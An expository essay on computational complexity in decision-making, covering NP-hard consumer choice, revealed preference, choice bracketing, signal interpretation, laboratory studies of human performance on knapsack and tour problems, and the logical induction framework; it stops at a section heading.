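
Simon's remedy was to accept a good-enough option. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* shows that this doesn't always help, because finding an affordable basket of indivisible goods whose payoff exceeds a given threshold is also NP-complete. But when a basket's value is the sum of the values of its goods, the approximation scheme quickly finds a basket worth at least 99% of the best, so only thresholds very close to the optimum are hard to reach.

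### What purchases can reveal

Many economists claim only that some utility function fits what people buy, not that shoppers calculate anything. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that if any utility function fits a set of purchases, then so does one that a shopper could maximise in strongly polynomial time. They state in *Complexity and economics* (2011) that this function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including ones that don't appear in the data.

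A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose we know a shopper's budget, prices and basket for each of 52 weeks, and we can rank the 52 baskets so that each one is above all the others she could have afforded that week. Let the utility of any basket be the rank of the best of these 52 that it contains, so that anything extra adds no utility. To maximise this utility at new prices, she only has to price the 52 baskets and buy the highest-ranked one she can afford. This utility function fits all her purchases, even if she was really trying to solve a covering problem every week.

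The theorem applies only if some utility function fits the purchases, and there may be none for a shopper who uses a heuristic. The shopper who chooses by value per euro bought the lamp and the chair when she could have afforded the chair and the rug. Suppose the price of the lamp then rises to €20 and that of the rug falls to €20. The rug now offers the most value per euro, so she buys the rug and the chair for €40, although the lamp and the chair would have cost the same. Unless she is indifferent between the two baskets, no utility function fits both purchases. John's purchases are inconsistent in the same way, since he bought the latte when he could have had the car and later did the reverse at the same prices.

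The two theorems are therefore compatible. Gilboa and colleagues ask whether any fast algorithm can maximise every utility formula it is given, while Echenique and colleagues start with a finite list of purchases and can choose whichever formula fits. A shopper may be unable to maximise her real utility and still make purchases that fit a formula that is easier to maximise.

An economist can use the easier utility function to summarise the shopper's purchases, but not to measure how well off she is. If we saw only her first purchase, we could explain it by supposing that she prefers the lamp and the chair, and we would miss that she had settled for 160 when 220 was available.

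### Deciding one thing at a time

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, found that computational limits do restrict behaviour when choices involve risk. His agent faces n decisions, such as how much to invest in each of n assets, and cares about the list of uncertain results X₁, …, X_n. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function.
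- A Turing machine could make the agent's choices in time polynomial in the length of the description of the options.
- The agent has a choice for every pair of lotteries, and for every "product menu", which offers separate options in each decision and allows any combination.

Suppose also that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't mind which asset her income comes from. Camara proves that, if P and NP differ, her utility must have the form f(x₁) + … + f(x_n). She can then make each decision without considering the others, which is known as narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, she must be neutral towards risk.

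The dinner party shows why other utility functions can be hard to maximise. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, one for each of the host's conditions. For each guest, an agent chooses between "comes" and "stays away", and the choice pays €1 in every state whose condition it helps to meet. The agent needs only €1, so her utility is her total income or 1, whichever is smaller. Her expected utility reaches 1 only if her choices meet all three conditions, so maximising it answers the satisfiability question.

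If decisions are not assumed to be interchangeable, some of them can interact. In Camara's example, a consumer's need for sunscreen and her need for a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can plan her purchases separately for each possible location and then choose the location. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It works only if few decisions interact. To measure the interaction, he draws a line between every two decisions that interact, then finds the largest number of non-overlapping, connected groups of decisions such that at least one line joins every two groups. This number can grow no faster than the logarithm of n. The proof relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

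Camara reaches a different conclusion from Echenique and colleagues because the two papers assume different data. Echenique and colleagues assume a finite list of purchases, which is consistent with many utility functions, at least one of them easy to maximise. Camara assumes choices between all pairs of lotteries, which determine the utility function completely, apart from its scale, so an economist can't substitute an easier one.

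In a product menu, the choice in one decision never limits the choice in another, so additive utility makes the problem easy. A budget removes this independence, because a shopper who buys a rug has less money left for a chair. The knapsack problem, which models this shopper, is NP-hard even though utility is additive.

Bracketing can also leave an agent much worse off. Suppose exactly one of 100 mishaps will occur, and the first is slightly more likely than each of the others. An agent makes 100 decisions, and in each one she can insure against either the first mishap or the mishap with the same number as the decision. She could cover every mishap by choosing the matching one each time. If she considers each decision separately, however, she always insures against the first mishap, and her insurance pays out with a probability of about 1%.

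An agent who kept track of what she had already covered would do much better, but her choices would not maximise the expected value of any fixed utility function. Camara proves that, for many objectives, no agent can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result while choosing in polynomial time and maximising the expected value of some utility function. If she still chooses in polynomial time but does not have to maximise expected utility, she can guarantee at least half of the best possible result, so choices that appear irrational can leave her better off by her own standards.

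Laboratory evidence fits the prediction of narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of subjects, depending on the experiment, as narrow bracketers and 6–13% as people who consider their decisions together. But a computer could solve these laboratory tasks instantly, so NP-hardness can't directly explain the bracketing. At most, people may carry over a habit they learned from larger problems.

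Purchase data would be harder to use as a test. In *Testing for separability is hard*, Echenique (2014) proves that deciding whether consumption data fit separable preferences is computationally hard. The theorem doesn't cover lotteries, so it doesn't apply directly to Camara's prediction, but it suggests that economists may face the same kind of computational obstacle as the consumers they study.

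### Working out what a signal means

A choice can be hard even when there are few options. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a preprint dated 31 August, Liu (2026) studies agents with a small, fixed set of options who must interpret a piece of evidence. An agent can use Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities if she knows how likely the evidence would be in each possible state of the world. Liu's agent knows the process that produced the evidence, but has to work out those likelihoods herself.

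Suppose a shopping app recommends a blender. Blenders are equally likely to be good or bad. The shopper's payoff is 10 if she buys a good one, 1 if she buys a bad one and 5 if she buys nothing. She should buy if the probability that the blender is good, given the recommendation, is at least 4/9. The app publishes its program, which includes some random steps, but not how often it recommends good blenders and bad ones.

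Liu proves that the difficulty depends on what the shopper demands. If one option were best in every state, she could choose it. Otherwise, someone can write a program for which the probability is just above 4/9 if most assignments satisfy a certain formula, and just below 4/9 if they don't. To make the best choice every time, she would have to determine whether most assignments satisfy the formula. This problem is in PP, a class that includes all of NP.

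Accepting less than the best may not help, because the shopper can meet some looser standards while ignoring the app. If she never buys, she gets 5, which is at least 50% of the best expected payoff after any signal, because the most she can get is 10. If she always buys, she gets an average of 5.5. She would average 7.5 if she always knew which blenders were good, so 5.5 is at least 73% of the best possible average.

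| Guarantee | Without using the signal | Can a polynomial-time method always do better? |
|---|---|---|
| The best choice after every signal | Impossible here | No, if P ≠ PP |
| A share of the best payoff after every signal | 50% | No, if P ≠ NP |
| A share of the best average payoff | 73% | No, if BPP ≠ SZK |
| The same, with 99% confidence and few possible signals | 73% | Yes, up to any share below 100% |

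Tossing a suitably weighted coin raises the 50% in the second row to 69% on average, but improving on 69% is also hard. The condition in the third row is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and some cryptography relies on it.

The first two results hold even if the app can send only two signals. One of them might be so rare that it would never appear in any reasonable number of simulations. A guarantee for every signal must still hold for that one, although a guarantee on average need not.

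To use the method in the last row, the shopper runs the app's program many times for good blenders and many times for bad ones, counts how often each leads to the signal she has seen, and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. By Liu's formula, if there are two possible signals, about 8,800 runs for each type are enough to reach 95% of the best average payoff with 99% confidence. If there are 2⁴⁰ possible signals, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ runs. Liu leaves open whether a method without randomness could give such a guarantee when there are few signals.

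### Does the worst case matter in a supermarket?

All these hardness results concern the worst case, so an ordinary shopper might never meet a difficult instance. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers this objection with the example of an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. Someone who can't wait a year could stop it after a minute and choose something worse. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but points out that it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. He thinks the objection shows a need for a more flexible definition of rationality.

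Camara is right about the definition, but the reply limits what his theorem predicts. The person who stops after a minute doesn't maximise any utility function exactly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect her to bracket her decisions. He also notes that a fast algorithm can store the best choice for any finite collection of menus, so his results restrict how choices vary across all possible menus, not what anyone does in one particular shop.

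He answers the objection that people aren't Turing machines by saying that the theorems assume only that people can't efficiently solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard. If someone could make the choices he calls intractable, we could use those choices to solve such problems, which would be a remarkable discovery.

Gilboa and colleagues also limit their claim by income. They consider utility maximisation a reasonable model of a graduate student living on $25,000 a year, who has little left to allocate after rent and food, but doubt that it describes the same person once she is a professor with a much larger income. Liu notes that the hardness results don't make every signal difficult to interpret, and suggests average-case or smoothed analysis to find out how often hard cases arise in economically relevant settings. Such an analysis might show that hard cases are rare, as it did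 for the simplex method.

For everyday shopping, polynomial time may have the opposite flaw of overestimating what people can compute. Camara remarks that even adding two numbers can be challenging if they are long enough. A computer fills a table of 5 million cells almost instantly, but no shopper can do it in their head. A shopper may therefore fail to find the best basket even when the instance is easy for a computer, and only experiments can show which instances people find hard.

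## Experiments with people: does computational hardness predict human performance?

Some cognitive scientists use complexity theory to reject theories of the mind before running any experiment. Others give people NP-hard problems in a laboratory and check whether measures of difficulty from computer science predict how well people do.

### Must thinking be tractable?

A theory of a mental ability is often a function that maps each situation to a response. For example, one theory is that people explain what they see by picking the most probable combination of causes. Finding that combination is NP-hard in general. With 40 possible causes, each present or absent, there are about 10¹² combinations.

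The tractable cognition thesis of the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij holds that a mind can compute only functions that need realistic amounts of time and memory, which in the simplest version means polynomial time. If P and NP differ, and a brain is at most polynomially faster than an ordinary computer, no brain can find the most probable causes quickly in every situation, so any theory in which people do this must be wrong or incomplete. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have found many models of planning, learning and reasoning infeasible in this sense, including models of analogy and Bayesian inference.

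The thesis rules out such a theory only if the theory is meant to cover all situations. People might still find the most probable causes in every situation they actually meet, and under the fixed-parameter version of the thesis, the theorist must say what makes those situations easy. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the instance, k is some other feature of it and c is a constant. The function f may grow exponentially, but it depends only on k.

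Suppose a host has 100 possible guests, some of whom are feuding with each other, and wants to drop as few people as possible so that no feuding pair remains. This problem is NP-hard. If dropping five people is enough, the host could find them by checking all of the roughly 75 million groups of five. But at least one person in each feuding pair has to go, so the host can instead pick any feud and try dropping each of the two people in turn. Each choice leaves fewer feuds, and five choices in a row produce at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. If 50 people have to go, this method could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

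A theory that people solve this problem is therefore plausible if they meet it only when few guests have to go. The theory also predicts that people will fail when many guests have to go, which can be tested. Not every feature of a problem helps in this way. For example, nobody knows a comparable algorithm for finding k guests who all know one another, and most experts believe none exists.

Van Rooij and Todd Wareham argued that an intractable theory can't always be defended with the common reply that people only approximate the function. Some problems are NP-hard even to approximate roughly, and in others an answer can be nearly as good as the best one and have nothing in common with it. Suppose the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms is flu, with probability 0.30, and the next is an allergy combined with lack of sleep, with probability 0.29. A procedure that returns the second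 explanation achieves 97% of the best value but gives the wrong diagnosis. Someone who says that people approximate still has to specify what people compute and show that it is tractable.

Few studies have tested the thesis itself. Franco's *Computational complexity of decisions* (2021) lists fixed-parameter tractability among topics for future work. He and his colleagues have run experiments on a related question, whether people do worse on computationally harder instances.

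### Eight knapsacks

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people aged 18 to 30 eight instances of the knapsack problem, with two attempts at each. Participants clicked on items to add or remove them, and the screen showed the total value and weight. They had four minutes for each attempt and could earn up to $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value of the items they submitted.

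The researchers measured how hard each instance was with an algorithm by Sartaj Sahni. It tries every set of k items as a starting point and fills the remaining space in order of value per unit of weight. The difficulty of an instance, called Sahni-k, is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best selection.

The shop with the lamp, the chair and the rug has a Sahni-k of 2. With k = 0, the algorithm picks the lamp and the chair, for a total value of 160. With k = 1, it does best by starting with the rug and adding the lamp, for a total of 180. It tries the chair and the rug together only when k = 2, which gives 220. Ten items have 45 possible starting sets with k = 2 and 210 with k = 4.

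Participants found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts. They tried only 14 different sets of items on average, out of about 1,400 that filled the knapsack, so random search would have succeeded about 10% of the time. Success rates ranged from 3% to 74% across instances and from 6% to 56% across participants. Success fell as Sahni-k rose, as the number of items rose, and as the items' values and weights became more closely correlated, which makes it harder to see which items offer the most value for their weight.

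Murawski and Bossaerts also tested a measure they associated with dynamic programming, the number of items times the logarithm of the capacity, and found no significant relation with success. But this measure reflects the length of the input rather than the work the algorithm does. For an instance with ten items and a capacity of 1,900, it is about 109 bits, while the table the algorithm fills in has 19,000 cells. The result therefore doesn't show whether people do worse when the table is larger.

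In their first few moves, participants tended to pick items with a high value for their weight, as the simple heuristic does, but then their strategies diverged. Each person looked at 3.6% of the possible selections on average, while the group as a whole looked at 42.1%. On instances with a high Sahni-k, people who swapped several items at once did better. Most people seldom removed an incorrect item they had added early, so their first full knapsack strongly affected how close they came to the best selection.

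Participants spent an average of 172 seconds on each attempt and almost always stopped before the time limit. Those who spent longer submitted more valuable selections but were no more likely to find the best one. Many also seemed not to recognise the best selection when they found it, since 31% of those who found it on their first attempt missed it on their second.

Whether hardness predicts performance also depends on the measure used. The average submission was worth 97.4% of the best possible value, compared with 85.3% for a random full knapsack. Across the eight instances, submissions averaged a higher percentage where fewer people found the best selection, possibly because a hard instance has many selections almost as good as the best, so a good one is easy to find even though the best is difficult to identify. Participants also had little reason to look for the best selection, since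 it would have earned them only about ten cents more than an average submission.

### Difficulty without an assumed method

Sahni-k measures difficulty for one algorithm. In *Carsten Murawski's research overview*, Murawski (2026) calls this a shortcoming of the 2016 study, because researchers usually don't know which algorithms people use, and different people probably use different ones.

Franco and colleagues therefore looked for measures that don't depend on the participant's method. They used three NP-complete yes-or-no problems: whether some tour is no longer than a given limit, whether a formula is satisfiable, and whether some selection of items reaches a target value within a weight limit. Each problem has a threshold, like the critical ratio for random formulas, where the usual answer changes from "yes" to "no" and algorithms take longest on average. The researchers say that instances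 near this threshold have high typical-case complexity.

Typical-case complexity is an average over many random instances. For single instances, the researchers defined instance complexity as the distance between what the question demands and the best that is possible. In the knapsack version, it is

IC = |target value − best possible value| / total value of all the items.

A low IC means a hard instance, despite the measure's name. In the shop, the three items are worth 280 in total and the best basket is worth 220. If the target is 100, IC is 120/280, or 0.43, and five baskets reach the target. If the target is 210, IC is only 0.04, and one basket reaches it. IC is also 0.04 if the target is 230, but no basket reaches that, so the answer is "no".

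The researchers recruited 24 people for the satisfiability task and 23 for the tour task, and took the knapsack results from an earlier study. In the satisfiability task, each clause was shown as a light bulb with three switches under it, and the participant had to decide whether all the bulbs could be on at once.

| Problem | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer near the threshold, relative to elsewhere | Variation between instances explained by IC |
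|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 0.12 | 74% |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 0.27 | 47% |

At these odds, a participant who answers 95% of the easier tour questions correctly would answer about 70% correctly near the threshold. Participants also took about 5 seconds longer on tours and 16 seconds longer on formulas near the threshold. When the answer was "yes", they did better if there were more solutions. In the knapsack task, everyone had the same fixed time, so an effect on time could not be measured.

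The satisfiability results are weaker than the others. An earlier conference abstract, *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues), reported that instance complexity (IC) affected performance in all three problems. The 2022 paper adds that IC is 0 for every satisfiable formula, because the best possible result is always to meet all the clauses, so the measure can't distinguish one satisfiable formula from another. Participants also did worse on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, which could account for the apparent effect of IC. The effect on time was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

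The measures don't refer to an algorithm, but the choice of instances partly depended on one. Near the threshold, the researchers picked half of the instances from those that were harder than average for a solver called Gecode and half from those that were easier.

Instance complexity can also predict errors for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness. Suppose someone judges whether a tour can be kept within a length limit by estimating the shortest tour by eye, usually to within 10%. They will answer correctly when the limit is far from the shortest length and often be wrong when it is close. The same would happen if people had a few seconds to judge whether 20 numbers add up to more than 1,000, although addition is easy for a computer. Franco and colleagues note that their measures also apply to problems in P. This makes the measures more widely useful, but it means that an effect of instance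 complexity is not evidence that NP-hardness matters.

The researchers have evidence against the idea that participants only tried options at random. If they had, their accuracy on questions whose answer is "no" shouldn't have depended on IC, because no option works in any of those questions. It did depend on IC, so the researchers infer that people rule out many options without trying each one. But estimating by eye would produce the same pattern, at least for tours.

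### Hard instances in a brain scanner

Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, gave 20 people 56 of the earlier knapsack instances in a brain scanner. Participants answered 78% correctly, and their odds of a correct answer were about two thirds lower near the threshold. They had 22 seconds to think. Standard choice experiments are too quick for studying long deliberation because, as *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* notes, people choose between two similar items in a fraction of a second.

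The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity with a delay of several seconds. In the last quarter of the thinking time, the anterior insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the intraparietal sulcus were more active on hard instances. Earlier research had linked the first two regions to uncertainty and mental control, and the intraparietal sulcus to arithmetic.

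The researchers had expected a difference between hard and easy instances from early on, because a participant can estimate typical-case complexity straight away by dividing the target by the total value of the items. But they found no difference in the first quarter, and in the second quarter several regions were more active on the easy instances. They did find early differences between instances whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no". They call this perplexing, because knowing the answer amounts to having solved the problem.

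These regions respond to many kinds of demanding task, so their activity doesn't identify computational hardness as the cause. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept working for longer on the hard instances. The study also casts some doubt on an explanation that Murawski and Bossaerts gave for their results, that harder instances need more working memory. After combining their data with those of an earlier study, Franco and colleagues found only weak links between knapsack performance and tests of basic mental abilities, and only the link with mental arithmetic was significant.

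### Problems that differ in how well they can be approximated

In *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested the claim that people's heuristics bring them close to the best choice even when they can't find it. They compared three NP-hard problems with different proven approximation guarantees.

An algorithm with an approximation guarantee of r is called r-approximate. Theorists sort NP-hard problems into classes according to which values of r are possible:

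- A problem is in APX if a polynomial-time algorithm is r-approximate for some fixed r, such as 1.5.
- It has a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) if there is such an algorithm for every r above 1. The time may rise steeply as r approaches 1, for example as n to the power of 1/(r − 1), which is n¹⁰ for answers within 10% of the best and n¹⁰⁰ for answers within 1%.
- It has a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) if the time is also polynomial in 1/(r − 1), as in the scheme for the knapsack problem.
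- It is inapproximable if no polynomial-time algorithm is r-approximate for any fixed r, assuming that P and NP differ.

Every problem with an FPTAS also has a PTAS, and every problem with a PTAS is in APX.

In the experiment, 24 participants tried 24 instances of each of three problems. Each instance had ten cities and a 90-second time limit. One problem was to find the quickest route between two cities without exceeding a budget, which has an FPTAS. Another was the tour problem with straight-line distances, which has a PTAS. The last was the tour problem with travel times drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, which the researchers class as inapproximable. They showed the travel times as numbers and scrambled the positions of the cities on the screen, so participants couldn't solve the straight-line version by looking at the map.

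The score for each answer was the best possible value divided by the submitted one, so a perfect answer scored 1.

| Problem | Class | Average score | Found the best answer | Possible answers | Average score of a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route with a budget | FPTAS | 0.87 | 56% | about 112 | 0.22 |
| Tour, straight-line distances | PTAS | 0.83 | 4% | 181,440 | 0.55 |
| Tour, random travel times | inapproximable | 0.69 | 4% | 181,440 | 0.37 |

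The scores follow the order of the classes. Yadav and colleagues conclude that properties of a problem predict how well people approximate the best answer, whichever heuristics they use. Participants spent more time on both tour problems than on the route problem, so a lack of effort does not explain their lower scores on the tours.

However, the route problem was easier for a more obvious reason. It had about 112 possible answers on average, while each tour problem had 181,440. In 19 of the 24 route instances, the best route contained only three cities, apparently including the start and the end. Ten cities allow at most eight such routes, so a participant could check them all. Consistent with this, participants found the best route more than ten times as often as the best tour, although the researchers had expected no difference on this measure because all three problems are NP-hard.

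### Does the worst case explain the average?

The two tour problems make a fairer comparison because they have the same number of cities, connections and possible answers. But the approximation classes describe an algorithm's worst instance, while the experiment measured average scores on random instances. Yadav and colleagues suggest why the classes might still predict the averages. Which instance is worst depends on the algorithm, and people use many different methods. At the extreme, a varied group might resemble someone who picks answers at random. Random answers score 0.55 on average for straight-line tours and 0.37 for random travel times, which ranks the two problems in the same order as the classes do. The researchers stress that participants did much better than random and that this can be only part of the explanation.

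The study's own figures for the route problem count against it. A random route scores 0.22, lower than a random tour of either kind, although that problem is in the easiest class and people scored highest on it. The analysis excludes the route problem because its possible answers differ in number and length. This is a good reason not to compare random scores across the three problems, but it applies equally to the participants' scores.

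Randomly generated instances are also much easier to approximate than the problem's class suggests. The proof that the tour problem is inapproximable relies on allowing some distances to be enormous compared with others. With travel times between 1 and 1,000, even a tour chosen at random is at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest. Alan Frieze proved in 2004 that, when distances are random in this way and there are many cities, a polynomial-time algorithm almost always finds a tour close to the shortest.

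The score can change even if the participant's task doesn't. Suppose the best tour takes 1,950 minutes and someone submits one that takes 2,800, which scores 1,950/2,800, or 0.70. If every leg took 1,000 minutes longer, every ten-city tour would take 10,000 minutes longer. The same tour would still be best and just as hard to find, but the same submission would score 11,950/12,800, or 0.93. The problem would also move into APX, because a direct trip would never take longer than a detour. The approximation class would correctly predict the higher score, but only because of how we calculate the score.

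Some of the difference between the two tour problems may still reflect how people search. Participants closed 61% of the gap between a random answer's score and a perfect score on straight-line tours, and 51% on tours with random travel times.

### From theorems about growth to ten cities

NP-hardness concerns how running time grows as instances become larger, and these experiments used very small instances. Six items can form only 64 baskets, and five switches have only 32 settings. The thresholds also differed from those in the theory of large instances. Random formulas with five variables change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.8 clauses per variable, compared with 4.27 for very large ones. A computer can solve all these instances almost instantly, so results on them can neither confirm nor refute the claim that people can't solve NP-hard problems in general.

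A better test of that claim would include a problem in P for comparison. Every problem in these experiments was NP-hard, so the results can't show whether people find NP-hard problems more difficult than others. The assignment problem would be a good choice. With ten workers and ten jobs, it has 3.6 million possible answers, 20 times as many as the problem of finding the shortest tour of ten cities, but the Hungarian method solves it in about 1,000 steps. If people did as badly on it as on tours, NP-hardness would explain little of their difficulty.

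Another test is to vary the size of the instances and measure how solution time grows. In 2006, Matthew Dry and colleagues did this for tours drawn on maps of 10 to 120 cities and found that people's solution times grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities. This is consistent with complexity theory, because people don't reliably find the shortest tour. It also fits the tractable cognition thesis, since people seem to use a fast procedure that gives good tours without guaranteeing the best one.

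Yadav and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other problems because reductions connect all NP-complete problems. But a reduction preserves difficulty only up to a polynomial, and it can turn a task that is easy for a person into a very hard one. The dinner party problem with three guests takes a moment to solve in words, but as a knapsack problem it has nine items with prices of up to six digits.

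Franco and colleagues' stronger reply is that they found similar effects in a visual task, a logical task and an arithmetical one, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one task produced them. In satisfiability, they controlled for the number of clauses, since hard formulas might simply contain more to read, and the effect of the threshold remained. They also consider small instances an advantage, because a computer can solve them exactly and researchers can then calculate how hard each one is.

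Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of this research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*. He concedes that the theory "cannot decisively tell us which problems are most difficult", but maintains that its classifications predict people's performance and effort, and that it identifies the more difficult instances of a problem. The evidence is considerably better for the claim about instances than for the one about classifications. He also reports that people don't seem to decide in advance how much effort to put into a hard choice, and cites the lack of an early brain signal as support.

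Several studies have repeated the main findings, but mostly within one group of researchers and often with the same instances. An earlier study with 124 participants used the same eight knapsacks as Murawski and Bossaerts and also found that success fell as Sahni-k rose. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) found the same relation in *Not so smart?*, an experiment on the effects of stimulant drugs in which participants solved 50.3% of instances. These repetitions make it unlikely that the effect depends on who took part. They are weaker evidence that it would hold for other knapsacks, because eight instances can differ in many ways at once. Murawski and Bossaerts acknowledge that they had too few instances to separate the effect of Sahni-k from that of mistakes in division.

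Murawski thinks the relation between the mathematical properties of decisions and human performance is universal. His group has since moved on to everyday choices. In one experiment, participants had to pick the better of two credit cards with features taken from real offers, and in the harder cases they did little better than chance. A computer could compare the cards immediately, since there were only two options.

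## Logical induction: a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

Someone comparing two credit cards may have every relevant number and still not know which card is cheaper, because she hasn't finished the calculation. She can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, unlike uncertainty about a coin toss. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

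### A digit that nobody has computed

Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign a 10% probability to the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π being a 7. That probability seems reasonable, since there are ten possible digits and nobody is likely ever to compute this one. But the theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The definition of π fixes all of its digits, so if this one is a 7, that is a theorem, and every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability zero.

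The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose someone sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, a buyer who has computed the digit is certain to make 90 cents. To be safe from every possible buyer, the seller would have to know every mathematical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no opponent running in polynomial time can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

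### Prices and traders

Their model is a market that opens once a day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, describes it as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". It has three parts:

- On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%.
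- A separate process publishes proven statements and adds to the list every day. It could, for example, publish on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that produces an order on day n in time polynomial in n. The order specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and the reasoner has to accept it.

The size of a trader's order must change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could profit at every price from the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false. If the trader has to switch from buying to selling gradually, there is a price at which it does neither.

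We measure a trader's success by valuing its shares each day under every outcome for the unproven statements that is still possible, given what the process has published. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

### Selling sevens

Suppose that on day n the process publishes the nth decimal digit of π, and traders can bet on the digit at position 2ⁿ, which is usually far beyond the published ones. Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. One trader sells a single share, waits for the process to publish the digit, and then sells another.

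| Day of sale | Position of the digit | Day of publication | Worth if the digit is a 7 | Actual digit | Worth after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −70¢ | 4 | 30¢ |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | −40¢ | 5 | 60¢ |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | −10¢ | 2 | 90¢ |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 20¢ | not yet published | – |

If one in ten of these digits is a 7 in the long run, the trader makes an average of 20 cents per bet. Its winnings grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market.

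The trader has to wait between bets to limit its possible loss. A trader that sold a share every day would have received $4.80 by day 16, but 12 of its 16 bets would still be open. If all 12 digits turned out to be 7s, it would be down $7.20. Because the number of open bets keeps growing, its possible loss has no limit, so the definition doesn't count its trading as exploitation.

A reasoner that always charged 5 cents would lose in the same way to a trader that buys. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the statement about that day's digit approaches 10 cents, provided that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in every subsequence that an efficient method can pick out. The digits of π appear to meet this condition, but nobody has proved that they do.

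### How the algorithm finds the day's prices

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It starts by listing all polynomial-time traders, pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, it trades nothing that day.

The algorithm then limits each trader's losses. It makes one copy of the trader for every whole-dollar budget and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. On day n it combines the copies of the first n traders into a single trader by adding up their orders, after multiplying the orders of trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars by 2^−(k + b). These weights keep the combined trader from ever losing more than $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because a fixed share of unlimited winnings is still unlimited.

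Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the unproven statements turn out. Suppose the combined trader has two members. At price p, one would buy 8 × (0.10 − p) shares of a statement and the other would buy 2 × (0.40 − p), where a negative number means a sale. Together they would buy 1.6 − 10p shares, which is zero at 16 cents. At that price the first member sells 0.48 of a share and the second buys it, so the combined trader gains nothing. If the second member later loses its whole budget, its orders shrink to zero and the price falls to 10 cents. Prices therefore move towards the forecasts of traders with good records.

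With many statements, the algorithm has to find all the prices at once. Suitable prices always exist because the orders are continuous, and the algorithm tries rational prices until it finds some that are close enough. If it limits the combined trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, the total gain never exceeds $1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

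### Holding out against every efficient method

The criterion applies to every polynomial-time trader, much as a lower bound in complexity theory applies to every algorithm for a problem, and it leaves the reasoner's own algorithm open. If an efficient method can detect a pattern in mathematics, some trader uses that method, so the reasoner's prices must eventually reflect the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Aaronson with part of the inspiration, since he had argued that complexity theory bears on the problem of agents who are assumed to know all logical consequences.

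A logical inductor learns to trust a reliable source of theorems before anyone has checked them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to check its output for input n is to run it for 2ⁿ days. The statement "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and its price on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though checking it for n = 30 takes about a billion days. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least a cent and repeat. "Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

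Prices also become consistent with the logical relations between statements whose truth is still unknown. For example, exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" is true. If their prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each and later pay out $1, for a profit of 10 cents whatever the digit is. The total must therefore approach $1, even while nobody can compute the digit.

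These results hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. The reasoner could set every price to zero on each of the first trillion days and still meet the criterion.

### From beliefs to choices

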